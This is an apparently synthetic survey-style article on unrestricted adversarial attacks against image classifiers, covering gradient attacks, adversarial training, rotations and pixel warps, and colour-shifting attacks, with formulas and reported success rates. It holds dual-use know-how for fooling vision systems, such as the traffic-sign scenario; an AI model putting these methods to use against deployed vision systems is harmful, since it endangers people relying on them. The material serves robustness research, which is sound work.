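# Unrestricted adversarial attacks on image models, and why they have been studied less than bounded ones

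## What makes an attack unrestricted

An adversarial example is an input that someone has made or chosen so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer where people would give the right one. The textbook case in image recognition is a photograph of a dog overlaid with a faint pattern, which people still recognise as a dog but the model labels "ostrich". In *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021) credit Szegedy and colleagues with the discovery in 2013. Most research since then has dealt with bounded attacks, in which the change to the pixels must stay within a fixed and usually tiny limit. An unrestricted attack has no such limit. The attacker may rotate a photograph, recolour it, repaint it with a generative model or create a new picture from nothing, provided that people still recognise what it shows. Published definitions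 differ on whether people may also notice the tampering, so the same image can succeed as an attack under one definition and fail under another.

### From pixels to a wrong answer

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each holding three whole numbers between 0 and 255 for red, green and blue. A neural network classifier processes these numbers in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function to the next layer. The last layer produces one score per class, so a model for ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, produces a thousand scores. A final function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the class with the highest probability is the model's prediction.

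Training requires a measure of how wrong the model's answer is, called the loss. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class, so it is close to zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. The training program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is how fast the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and then shifts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss.

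An attacker uses the same calculation the other way round. He leaves the weights alone, computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, and shifts the pixels in the direction that raises the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, cut this down to a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the weights, L the loss and ε the size of the step. Every colour value goes up or down by ε, whichever raises the loss.

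Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such a small step matters using a single unit that multiplies n inputs by n weights of average size m and sums the results. If the attacker moves each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output grows by ε·m·n. This change increases with the number of inputs, even though no input moves by more than ε, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. Random noise of the same size has far less effect because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. In their best-known demonstration, a step of 0.007, about the smallest difference that an 8-bit image file can record, changed the answer of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier. On handwritten digits, with a much larger step of a quarter of the brightness range, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its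 wrong answers.

### The bounded problem

Written out, the task of a bounded attack is:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

The change to the image is δ, and ‖δ‖ₚ is its size under a chosen lp norm. The two most common norms are l∞ ("l-infinity") and l2. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single colour value. The l2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, the standard budget, or maximum size of the change, is 8/255 in the l∞ norm, so a colour value of 100 may end up anywhere between 92 and 108. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) still calls this budget standard. RobustBench, the public leaderboard for defended models, has four tracks (Bunzel, 2026, *VanillaBench*): two with this budget, for CIFAR-10 and its hundred-class counterpart CIFAR-100, one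 with an l∞ budget of 4/255 for ImageNet, and one with an l2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10.

The l2 and l∞ norms rule out different changes. On a scale from 0 to 1, an l2 budget of 0.5 allows an attacker to change one colour value by 0.5 if all the others stay the same. An l∞ budget of 8/255 forbids that change, but it allows the attacker to change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 at once. That is an l2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the l2 budget.

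A small budget also means that researchers don't have to ask people to label the altered images, because people will give an image the same label as the original photograph if the two are close enough. That stops being true as the budget grows. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who can change each pixel value by more than half its range can turn any picture into a uniform grey. This fools every classifier, but the errors are meaningless because the original label no longer applies.

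Projected gradient descent became the field's standard attack. It builds on the single gradient step, a method designed for speed. An earlier refinement had replaced the one large step with several smaller ones, clipped to the same limit on perturbation size, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) reports that this gave better results.

1. Pick a random starting point within the budget around the original image.
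2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of the current image.
3. Move every colour value by a small step α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
4. Wherever a value now lies more than ε from the original, set it back to the nearest allowed value. Do the same for values that have left the range from 0 to 255.
5. Return to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

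In symbols, x^(t+1) = Π(x^t + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x^t, y))), where Π is the correction in step 4. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8 and α = 2 on the 0–255 scale, with 7 rounds during training and 20 for their hardest test. To check whether the starting point mattered, they restarted the attack from 100,000 random points for each of five images per dataset. The final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. From these results they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

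Adversarial training turns the attack into a defence. During training, the program replaces each image with the worst version that the attack can find and then adjusts the weights to classify that version correctly:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the defender solves the outer minimization. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained in this way classified 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% under the 20-round attack. With ordinary training, the same kind of network reached 95.2% on clean images. Defenses have since improved considerably. Bunzel gives 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under attack for the most robust of 98 CIFAR-10 models, measured with AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks. That may not be the record, because *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks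 a different network first on the same leaderboard. The best undefended model reaches 99.5% on clean images.

All of these figures hold only for changes inside the budget. Mądry and colleagues noted this limitation and left fuller notions of visual similarity to later research. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it by counting images. With a budget of 16 on the 0–255 scale, the attacker can reach at most 32 of the 256 possible values at each pixel, or one in eight. Because that fraction is multiplied by itself once for every pixel, the images within the budget of any ImageNet test image make up a vanishingly small share of all possible images. The count overstates the gap, since most possible images are meaningless static, but almost all the images that people would recognise without hesitation also lie outside the budget.

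### Attacking a model from outside

To compute a gradient, an attacker needs white-box access, which means having the model's weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the weights and can at most send images to the victim model and see its answers. Attackers usually get around this by training or downloading a surrogate model that they can inspect. They build the adversarial image against the surrogate and hope that it also fools the victim. Transferability is how often such images do so. Goodfellow and colleagues thought that the linear behaviour behind the εmn argument also explained transfer, since models that learn the same task end up with similar weights and so share weaknesses.

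Attacks transfer much less well to a model with adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues ran the same 7-round attack on their defended CIFAR-10 network, which had 87.3% accuracy on clean images. Accuracy fell to 50.0% when they computed the attack images with the network's own gradients, to 64.2% when they used an independently trained copy, and to 86.0% when they used a copy without adversarial training. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) traces the interest in unrestricted attacks to this sort of result, arguing that researchers began to try larger changes because small ones fooled classifiers less reliably as defences improved, especially when the attack had to transfer.

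### Generated images and automatic measures

A small budget keeps an attack from changing what an image shows, but when the changes are larger, someone has to check that the image still shows the same thing. Researchers with thousands of images would rather not ask people about each one, so they commonly use two automatic measures instead.

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares two images. It passes both through a network already trained to recognise objects and measures the distance between their internal features at every position in several layers. It then averages the distances within each layer and adds up the averages. A low value means that the images are similar in the features that matter for recognition, even if many pixel values differ. FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares two sets of images and can't assess a single picture. It summarises the features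 of each set by their average and spread, then measures how far apart the summaries are, so generated pictures score well if, as a set, they resemble real photographs. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*, Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021) used FID to check naturalness and LPIPS to stop entrants from submitting unrelated photographs from the web.

Neither measure can replace human judges. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) reports lower LPIPS for a modified bounded attack but notes that this does not directly show that people notice the changes less. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) criticize many attack papers for relying on automated metrics that predict human perception poorly.

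Many unrestricted attacks depend on a model that can produce images. The older kind is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers, called the latent, into an image. The discriminator is trained to tell real photographs from the generator's images, while the generator is trained to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Shu and colleagues, 2018) used a variant in which the generator also takes a class label as input and an auxiliary classifier checks that the image fits the label. After training, an attacker can set the label to "3" and search through the latents, rather than the pixels, for one that produces an image the victim model misclassifies.

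Diffusion models have largely replaced GANs as image generators. In training, a program adds random noise to photographs in many small steps until only noise is left, and a network learns to estimate the noise at each step so that the program can subtract it. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. In many of these systems, the process runs on a latent, a compressed version of the image, and a decoder turns the final latent back into pixels. The program can also start from a real photograph with only some noise added. The result keeps much of the photograph's layout but changes its details, which makes diffusion models useful for both editing and attacks.

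### The competing definitions

Song and colleagues gave the loosest formal definition. Let o(x) be the label that people give to an image x and f(x) the label that the model gives. A bounded adversarial example is an image within ε of a test image that the model classifies correctly, where people give both images the same label but the model gets the altered one wrong. An unrestricted adversarial example is any image x that looks realistic to people and for which o(x) ≠ f(x). Bounded examples are a special case of unrestricted ones.

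Brown and colleagues, most of them at Google Brain, arrived at much the same idea in the same year while planning a contest in which models would have to tell birds from bicycles. Attackers could submit any unambiguous image. An image counted as unambiguous if at least three people judged it and all of them were certain of the label. The judges also had to confirm that the object was whole, unobstructed and real, not a toy or a painting, although a photorealistic rendering would pass. They were not asked about unusual colours or signs of editing, and attackers did not have to start from an existing photograph.

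For the 2021 ImageNet competition, Chen and colleagues described unrestricted examples as the product of "large and visible modifications" that do not affect what a person recognises. Entrants had to alter given photographs, so this version starts from an original. Although the description includes visible change, human judges in the final round also marked image quality. Akhtar and colleagues instead used the term for attacks that replace a natural image with a generated one of the same meaning, and conceded in a footnote that usage varies. Read narrowly, their definition would exclude a photograph that has only been rotated.

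Fazlija and colleagues found this too loose and wrote a definition with three conditions. They assume that the original has exactly one correct label and that the model gets it right. Without that assumption an attacker could leave an already misclassified photograph untouched and claim a success, or push the model from one valid label to another in a picture with two objects. The conditions on the altered image are then these:

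- The label that most people choose for it is the same as for the original.
- The model's answer differs from that label.
- People's average rating of how real it looks differs from the average for unaltered images by no more than a set tolerance.

The ratings run from −2, "definitely modified", to +2, "definitely real", and the tolerance in their study is 0.2. Altered pictures are compared with the whole pool of source photographs, so they aren't penalized for sharing the poor lighting and low resolution of old ImageNet images. The definition excludes images made from scratch, like those of Song and colleagues, because they have no original.

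The first condition is that the attack preserves the image's meaning. The third, which is new, is that the attack is imperceptible. Fazlija and colleagues present this third condition as a formal version of what the two contest papers had already asked for informally. That is hard to reconcile with the papers, since Brown and colleagues did not ask their judges about tampering, and Chen and colleagues wrote of changes that people can see.

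Suppose an attacker turns the dog in a photograph bright green. Everyone who looks at it still sees a dog, but the model classifies it as a lizard. Under the rule of Brown and colleagues, applied to dogs instead of birds, this is a valid attack, because the judges are certain it is a dog and nobody asks them about the colour. It also fits the description by Chen and colleagues, because the change is large and visible but people can still recognise the dog. But it meets only the first two of the three conditions in the definition by Fazlija and colleagues. Unaltered photographs averaged about 0.92 on their scale in the first experiment, so an altered image would need at least 0.72 to meet the third condition, and a bright green dog would score near the bottom.

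The right verdict depends on what the attacker has to get past. Song and colleagues imagined someone who manufactures a new stop sign, in a different font or size, that drivers read easily but a car's vision system does not recognize. Nobody compares the sign with an original, so looking odd does little to hurt the attack. For that threat, an image only has to preserve its meaning, and the green dog is a real failure of the model. If a person inspects the images for signs of manipulation before they reach the model, the changes must also be imperceptible. Attack success rates therefore mean little unless one knows which test the images had to pass, because two papers that report 90% may be counting different things.

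The stricter definition also has a gap in practice. Fazlija and colleagues test it using averages over all the images an attack produces, so an attack that usually makes subtle changes but occasionally produces a green dog could pass. Passing therefore doesn't show that any particular image meets the definition.

### Budgets in latent space

Several recent attacks set a budget for how much the attacker may change the latent of a generative model, which the decoder then turns into an image. A small change to the latent can alter the colour of a wall or the texture of a coat, and can change the pixel values in that region by far more than 8/255. Fazlija and colleagues count these attacks as unrestricted, because their definition excludes only transformations characterised by an lp norm on the input pixels. In their view, a latent budget keeps the image close to the realistic images the generator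 has learnt, but not close to the original pixel by pixel.

The idea goes back at least to Song and colleagues, who penalised their search whenever an entry of the latent moved more than a small distance from a random starting value. They added the penalty for variety, because without it every attempt on a class might have ended at the same picture. They also noticed that a bounded attack is a special case of their method. If the "generator" just looks up a photograph in the test set, and the attacker may add only a little noise to its output, the method is close to projected gradient descent.

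On that view, the two families differ in the space where the attacker's limit applies, and limits in latent space are harder to compare across studies. A pixel budget of 8/255 is the same quantity in every study, but what a latent radius permits depends on the generator. The same radius can allow a faint change of shade in one model and a different coat in another. Fazlija and colleagues leave the possible disadvantages of latent budgets to future work.

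## Rotating, shifting and warping an image

An attacker can exceed the pixel budget without a generative model by rotating a photograph, shifting it sideways or stretching parts of it. These changes keep the photograph's colours but move them to slightly different places. They hardly matter to people, but they are very large by the measure a pixel budget uses.

If a picture is black on the left half and white on the right, shifting it one pixel to the right changes every pixel in the column just right of the edge from 255 to 0, the largest change possible. That is about 32 times the change of 8 that a budget of 8/255 allows. The shift also far exceeds an l2 budget of 0.5. In a picture the size of a CIFAR-10 image, it changes 96 colour values (32 rows times three colours) by their full range, which gives an l2 distance of about 9.8. Yet few people would notice the shift, and nobody would mind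 it. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) uses a one-pixel shift to argue that l2 distance is a poor guide to whether two images look alike.

### Searching a grid of rotations and shifts

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, measured how much damage plain rotations and shifts can do. Their attacker chooses only three numbers: an angle θ, a horizontal shift δu and a vertical shift δv. With positions measured from the centre of the image, the pixel at (u, v) moves to:

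u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu
v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

The attacker may rotate the image by up to 30° either way and shift it by roughly 10% of its size (3 pixels for CIFAR-10 and 24 for ImageNet). Black pixels fill the gaps at the borders.

They compared several ways of choosing the three numbers. Grid search tries five values for each shift and 31 for the angle, or 775 combinations, and succeeds if any of them fools the model. Gradient search starts from a random combination and takes 200 steps to increase the loss, as projected gradient descent does, but it adjusts the three numbers instead of the colour values. Another method, which needs much less computation, tries ten random combinations and keeps the one on which the model does worst. The table gives the remaining accuracy of two networks with standard training and one with adversarial training against l∞-bounded attacks.

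| Accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10, standard | ImageNet, standard | CIFAR-10, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 92.62 | 75.96 | 80.21 |
| One random rotation and shift | 60.93 | 63.39 | 58.33 |
| Gradient search | 62.69 | 63.12 | 33.24 |
| Worst of ten random tries | 20.13 | 47.83 | 19.38 |
| Grid search | 2.80 | 31.42 | 6.02 |

On the two standard networks, 200 gradient steps did about as much harm as a single random guess. To find out why, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift, and found many low peaks. A gradient search climbs the nearest peak and stops there, usually well below the highest one. For bounded noise, by contrast, Mądry and colleagues found that the starting point hardly mattered. Having only three numbers to adjust seems to make the problem worse, but it also makes a grid search practical. Trying 775 combinations takes little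 time, whereas nobody could run a grid search over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image. The grid search also requires no gradients, so it works as a black-box attack.

Rotations reduced accuracy more than shifts did. Grid search over rotations alone left 24.71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 44.98% on ImageNet, compared with 66.17% and 60.42% for shifts alone. The angles that fooled a network did not form one continuous range, so a network could misclassify an image at one angle and classify it correctly at a larger one.

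Rotating and shifting images lowered accuracy even when the whole picture stayed in the frame. The researchers trained networks on images with a black margin wide enough to hold every rotated and shifted version, and grid search still cut accuracy from 91.81% to 6.55% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.60% to 15.38% on ImageNet.

Adversarial training against bounded noise barely helped, as the last column of the table shows. On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, it lowered accuracy under grid search from 26.02% for the ordinary network to 1.20% for the adversarially trained one. When the researchers added bounded noise to the rotations and shifts, the losses in accuracy roughly added up. They concluded that resistance to one kind of change has little to do with resistance to the other.

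The obvious remedy is to rotate and shift the training images at random. This raised accuracy under grid search to 58.90% on CIFAR-10 but only to 32.90% on ImageNet, where it also lowered accuracy on unaltered images by ten points. Training on the worst of ten random versions of each image raised accuracy under grid search to 69.17% on CIFAR-10 and 52.76% on ImageNet, but took about six times as long. Adding a vote at test time gave the best results, about 82% and 56%. The network labels several randomly moved copies of the image, and the most common label is used. None of these figures is a guarantee, so other researchers have worked on certificates, which are proofs that no rotation within a given range changes the network's answer.

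Engstrom and colleagues kept the ranges small and assumed, without asking people to judge the images, that a slightly turned dog still looks like a dog. This is a safe assumption if the image only has to keep its meaning, but a photograph tilted by 30° with black wedges in its corners would hardly look unaltered. The attack therefore suits contests that only require a recognisable object, and Brown and colleagues included a spatial attack of this kind in the warm-up for their bird-or-bicycle contest.

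### Moving every pixel separately

Xiao and colleagues wanted distortions that people would not notice, so they replaced the single rotation and shift with a separate small displacement for every pixel. The full set of displacements is the flow field f. For pixel i of the new image, the flow (Δuᵢ, Δvᵢ) points back to the place in the original from which that pixel takes its colour:

(uᵢ, vᵢ) = (uᵢ_adv + Δuᵢ, vᵢ_adv + Δvᵢ)

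That place usually falls between pixels, so the program blends the four pixels around it, giving nearer ones more weight. This is bilinear interpolation:

xᵢ_adv = Σ x_q · (1 − |uᵢ − u_q|) · (1 − |vᵢ − v_q|), summed over the four neighbours q

If the black pixel next to the edge in the earlier example takes its colour from a quarter of a pixel to the right, its new value is 0.75 · 0 + 0.25 · 255, or about 64. This displacement is too small to see, but it changes the pixel's value by eight times as much as an 8/255 budget allows.

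The formula is differentiable, so the attacker can compute how the victim model's scores change with each displacement. He picks a wrong class t as the target and looks for the flow field that minimises:

L_adv(x, f) + τ · L_flow(f)

The first term handles the misclassification. With g(x_adv)ᵢ as the model's score for class i, it is:

L_adv = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ g(x_adv)ᵢ − g(x_adv)ₜ , κ )

Xiao and colleagues set κ to 0, so this term is positive as long as some other class outscores the target and reaches zero once the target draws level. The second term is the smoothness penalty, which compares each pixel p with its neighbours q:

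L_flow = Σ_p Σ_q √( (Δu_p − Δu_q)² + (Δv_p − Δv_q)² )

The penalty depends on how differently neighbouring pixels move, not on how far they move. Shifting the whole image therefore adds no penalty, while moving two neighbouring pixels apart adds a large one. The penalty's weight, τ, was 0.05 in the main experiments.

The attack nearly always worked on networks with ordinary training, with success rates of 99.56% and 98.84% on two CIFAR-10 networks and at least 99.95% on three MNIST networks. The displacements were concentrated along the edges of objects. In one ImageNet photograph of a mountain bike, nearly 90% of the flow fell on the bike, whether the target was a goldfish, a Maltese dog or a tabby cat.

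Adversarial training with projected gradient descent, which researchers then regarded as the best available defence, gave some protection against the warp. On the larger CIFAR-10 network trained this way, the warp succeeded 31.6% of the time, compared with 14.9% for the fast gradient sign method and 13.9% for the optimisation attack from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. On the smaller network, the figures were 49.19%, 22.8% and 21.4%. The comparison favours the warp because the other two attacks had to stay within the perturbation limit used in training, and because it omits projected gradient descent, the strongest bounded attack of the time.

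A simpler defence is to blur each image by averaging every pixel with its neighbours in a 3 × 3 square. This brought accuracy on warped CIFAR-10 images back to 45–50%. But when the attackers optimised the flow against the blur and the network together, their success rate returned to nearly 100%.

Unlike Engstrom and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues tested their images on people. They showed online workers 600 warped ImageNet-style photographs, each beside its original for two seconds, and asked which looked more realistic. Across 2,740 judgements by 93 people, workers chose the warped image 47.01% of the time, with a margin of 1.96 points either way. Guessing would give 50%, just outside that margin, so people probably did very slightly better than chance. This is good evidence that the warping is nearly imperceptible at a short glance. However, the test did not include the CIFAR-10 and MNIST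 images behind the success rates above, and on a 28-pixel digit a small warp is a much larger share of the picture.

Warping an image this subtly takes a lot of computation. A photograph of 299 by 299 pixels needs 178,802 displacement values, and *Fast Geometrically-Perturbed Adversarial Faces* (2018) identified the computation needed to optimise them all as the method's critical limitation.

Naderi, Goli and Kasaei (2021), in *Generating Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Three Parameteres*, went back to three numbers but allowed more kinds of distortion. They fix three points on the border of the image and let the attacker pull each one towards the centre, to between 20% and 100% of its original distance. The new positions determine a homography, the kind of distortion a flat picture undergoes when the camera moves. It can include tilt and shear as well as rotation and scaling. A discriminator,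 trained to tell warped images from originals, penalises unnatural results. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 75.40% to 20.42% for one network and from 74.69% to 23.98% for another. Random positions alone brought the second network down to 26.87%, so searching for better ones lowered its accuracy by only about three more points. Eleven volunteers labelled warped digits, and their majority vote matched the true label for 98% of the MNIST images and 89% of a set of photographed house numbers. The researchers did not run this check on ImageNet, where the distortions were milder on average but the classes are harder to tell apart.

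### Newer models

The networks in these experiments were mostly convolutional, meaning that they apply the same small filters across the whole image. Vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and process the patches together, have since become dominant, and they have no built-in tolerance for movement either. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, ran a grid search over shifts of up to 6 pixels in each direction on ImageNet images 224 pixels wide. The worst shift cut a small transformer's accuracy from 82.0% to 70.9%, and an even smaller one's from 70.4% to 50.9%. They attribute this partly to aliasing. When a layer shrinks the image, it keeps values only at fixed intervals, so a small shift changes which values it keeps. Their redesigned transformer filters out the finest detail before each such step and uses a form of attention (the operation that combines information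 across patches) that shifts do not disturb. It reached 81.3% under the worst shift, but training took 487 hours instead of 69.

Large training sets have not removed the problem. DINOv2 and OpenCLIP are widely used models trained on very large collections of images. *Lost in Translation* (2024) reports that moving an image by one pixel can change which other image these models place closest to it.

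Making a network more robust to shifts does not necessarily make it robust to rotations. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) modifies convolutional networks to make them more stable under shifts, but their accuracy still fell steadily as the angle of rotation grew from 0° to 20°. Some researchers therefore design architectures to handle rotation. In *A Unified Framework for Vision Transformers Equivariant to Discrete Subgroups of O(2)*, Ông and Bökman (2026) design transformers whose internal features turn with the image for a fixed set of angles, such as quarter turns or sixths of a turn. Preliminary results suggest that this improves recognition, but the mathematical guarantee holds only for the angles in the set, and an attacker can choose one in between.

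Another remedy is to turn the image back before classifying it. In *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025) attribute part of the weakness to people taking and posting mostly upright photographs. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, misclassifies objects seen from unusual viewpoints, and SAM, which outlines objects, makes mistakes when objects lie sideways. Their program generates several turned versions of an image, uses CLIP and an image generator to score how typical each one looks, and passes the most typical one to the classifier. It requires no retraining, and on flat rotations it beat an earlier method trained for that purpose. However, it can still pick a version that the classifier gets wrong.

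Evidence on vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in words, is less direct. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) showed such models two pictures and asked whether rotating the first could give the second. GPT-5.2 was right for 99.5% of photograph pairs and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 92.67%, but on handwritten characters from 50 scripts they scored only 75.55% and 76.90%. The smaller open model Qwen3-VL-8B almost always answered no, even for photographs. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The question was also harder than naming an object, and the models did better when asked only whether both pictures showed the same thing. Because the researchers used preset angles and did not search for the worst one, a high score does not show that a model would resist an attack.

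Two other studies tested whether models can reason about rotation, with different results. In *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026), two Qwen models had to predict what a piece of text would look like upside down, and neither got more than about 2% right under any of five prompts. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) found that models trained on images can match rotated objects, depending on their architecture, their training and which layer's features are used. A model that reasons poorly about rotation may still recognise a rotated object.

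Warping has also been used beyond photographs, in *SRAW-Attack* (2026), which targets programs that recognise objects in radar images. The attacker moves a set of control points, and a smooth mathematical surface called a thin-plate spline determines how the rest of the image moves. This leaves far fewer numbers to optimise than a separate displacement for every pixel, and the spline itself makes the warp smooth.

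## Changing the colours

Instead of warping an image, an attacker can change its colours and leave every edge in place, because people will recognise a car by its shape whether it is red or green. Researchers published five attacks of this kind between 2018 and 2022. All exceed the usual pixel budget, and they differ mainly in how they keep the new colours plausible.

### Turning the colour wheel

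The attack in *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018) first converts each pixel's red, green and blue numbers to hue, saturation and value. Hue is the position on the colour wheel. Saturation is how vivid the colour is, with grey at zero. Value is the largest of the red, green and blue numbers and roughly measures brightness. The attack then shifts every pixel's hue by the same amount, shifts every pixel's saturation by a second amount, and leaves value unchanged.

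A red pixel might have the RGB coordinates (200, 40, 40). Turning its hue by 120°, a third of the way round the colour wheel, gives (40, 200, 40), a green with the same saturation and value. The red channel falls by 160 and the green channel rises by 160, each 20 times the change that a budget of 8/255 allows.

With δ_H and δ_S as the two shifts and x* as the recoloured image, the task is:

minimise |δ_S| subject to f(x*) ≠ f(x)

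The attack can shift the hue by any amount, but a large change in saturation would leave the picture grey or garish. It makes up to 1,000 random tries, each drawing a hue shift from the whole colour wheel and a saturation shift from a range that starts at zero and widens with every try. The attacker only needs to see the model's prediction each time, so this is a black-box attack.

On CIFAR-10, the colour-shifting attack cut the accuracy of VGG16, a convolutional network, from 93.6% to 5.7%. More than 14% of the images fooled the network on the first try, which changes only the hue. Forcing a particular wrong answer was harder and worked 35.4% of the time. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which had kept 45.8% accuracy under their own 20-round attack, kept only 8.4% under this one. Training VGG16 on randomly recoloured images helped much more, raising its accuracy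 under attack to 69.1% but lowering its accuracy on unaltered images by 3.7 points.

Hosseini and Poovendran justify the attack by the "shape bias" of human vision, meaning that people name things by their shape more than by their colour. This is reasonable for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, since a purple frog is still a frog. However, the altered images may not look plausible. The attack applies the same shift to the whole picture, so turning a red car green also turns a blue sky red.

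### One smooth function for every colour

Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the two shifts with a function f that assigns a new colour to every possible colour. Pixels that start with the same colour also end with the same colour, so outlines and shading mostly survive. Their attack, ReColorAdv, stores f as a grid of 16 × 32 × 32 points in colour space and blends the eight nearest grid points for any colour in between. The attacker can therefore adjust 49,152 numbers instead of two. He looks for the f that minimises:

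L_adv(f, x) + λ · L_smooth(f)

The attack can move each colour only up to a set distance. Its loss has two terms, as in the warp of Xiao and colleagues. The first rewards misclassification, and the second is a smoothness penalty, which applies when neighbouring grid points move in different directions. Without enough smoothing, the attack might turn the light parts of a white car green and the dark parts purple.

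Distances between red, green and blue values poorly match the differences people see, and attacks in that space left bright green blotches. Laidlaw and Feizi therefore preferred CIELUV, a colour space in which colours the same distance apart look roughly equally different. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021) describes another way to use human colour perception, which is to change each pixel separately but measure the changes with CIEDE2000, a formula for how different two colours look.

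ReColorAdv needs white-box access. On CIFAR-10 it lowered the accuracy of ResNet-32, another convolutional network, from 92.2% to 3.0%. Adversarial training against bounded noise protected better against ReColorAdv than against hue shifts, probably because ReColorAdv changes colours much less. Its red, green and blue version can change each channel by at most about 25/255. A network trained against noise of 8/255 kept 50.6% accuracy, and one trained with TRADES, a refined form of adversarial training, kept 59.2%. But when Laidlaw and Feizi combined recolouring with bounded noise and the warp of Xiao and colleagues, the TRADES network fell to 5.7%. A network trained against all three at once kept 3.6%.

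They also tried converting every image to grey as a defence. A network trained on grey images had 88.3% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 4.1% under attack, hardly better than the 3.0% with colour. The defence fails because ReColorAdv can also make colours lighter or darker. Even the hue shift, which preserves the "value", changes the grey picture. With the usual conversion weights (0.299 for red, 0.587 for green and 0.114 for blue), the red pixel in the example becomes grey level 88 and its green replacement becomes 134.

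### Sparing skin, grass and sky

People have firm expectations about the colour of a face or a lawn, but a wall or a curtain could be almost any colour. Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro (2019) use this difference in their attack, *ColorFool*. The attack first runs a segmentation network, which divides a photograph into regions and labels each one as one of 150 kinds. The network was trained on ADE20K, a collection of annotated photographs.

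The attack then works in the Lab colour space, where L is lightness, a runs from green (negative) to red (positive), and b runs from blue (negative) to yellow (positive). It does not change lightness or the colours of people. Plants may change colour but must stay on the green side of a and the yellow side of b, while sky and water must stay on the green and blue sides. Everything else may take any colour. For example, if the a values of a lawn lie between −40 and −10, the attack may add anything from −88 to +10, which keeps the whole lawn between −128 and 0.

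The shifts are random within these ranges. On trial n of at most N, the program multiplies the shifts by n/N, so the first trials barely change the picture. It stops at the first version that fools the model. Like the hue attack, it uses only the model's answers.

On 3,000 ImageNet photographs, ColorFool succeeded 91.7% of the time against ResNet-50 and 93.4% against the smaller ResNet-18. It transferred less well than the plain hue shift. Images made against ResNet-50 fooled ResNet-18 in 34.8% of cases, compared with 54.0% for hue shifts. Shamsabadi and colleagues attribute the difference to the hue attack's large changes across the whole image, including the regions most informative to the classifier. But a version of ColorFool that spared no region transferred only slightly better, at 36.2%, so sparing faces, plants, sky and water explains little of the gap. The n/N scaling is a likelier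 cause, since an attack that stops at the smallest colour change that fools one network leaves little margin for fooling another.

The evidence that the colours look natural is weak. Shamsabadi and colleagues relied on NIMA, a network that predicts how highly people would rate a photograph. In attacks on ResNet-50 with ImageNet images, ColorFool's images scored 5.24 and the originals 5.23. The version that spared no region also scored 5.24, although they call its colours unrealistic. The scores therefore don't show that sparing these regions makes the pictures look more natural. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, nevertheless describes ColorFool's changes as undetected by humans.

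### Recolouring with a neural network

ColorFool depends on a hand-made list of regions. Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, instead took the knowledge of plausible colours from a network trained to colour black-and-white photographs. This network accepts hints, which are small patches of colour together with a mask that marks their positions. The attack, cAdv, strips the colour from a photograph and adjusts the hints and the mask until the recoloured picture fools the victim model:

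minimise J( F( C(X_L, X_ab, M) ), t ) over X_ab and M

Here X_L is the lightness of the photograph, X_ab the hints and M the mask. C is the colouring network, F the victim model, t the wrong class the attacker wants and J the loss for that class. Like ReColorAdv, this is a white-box attack.

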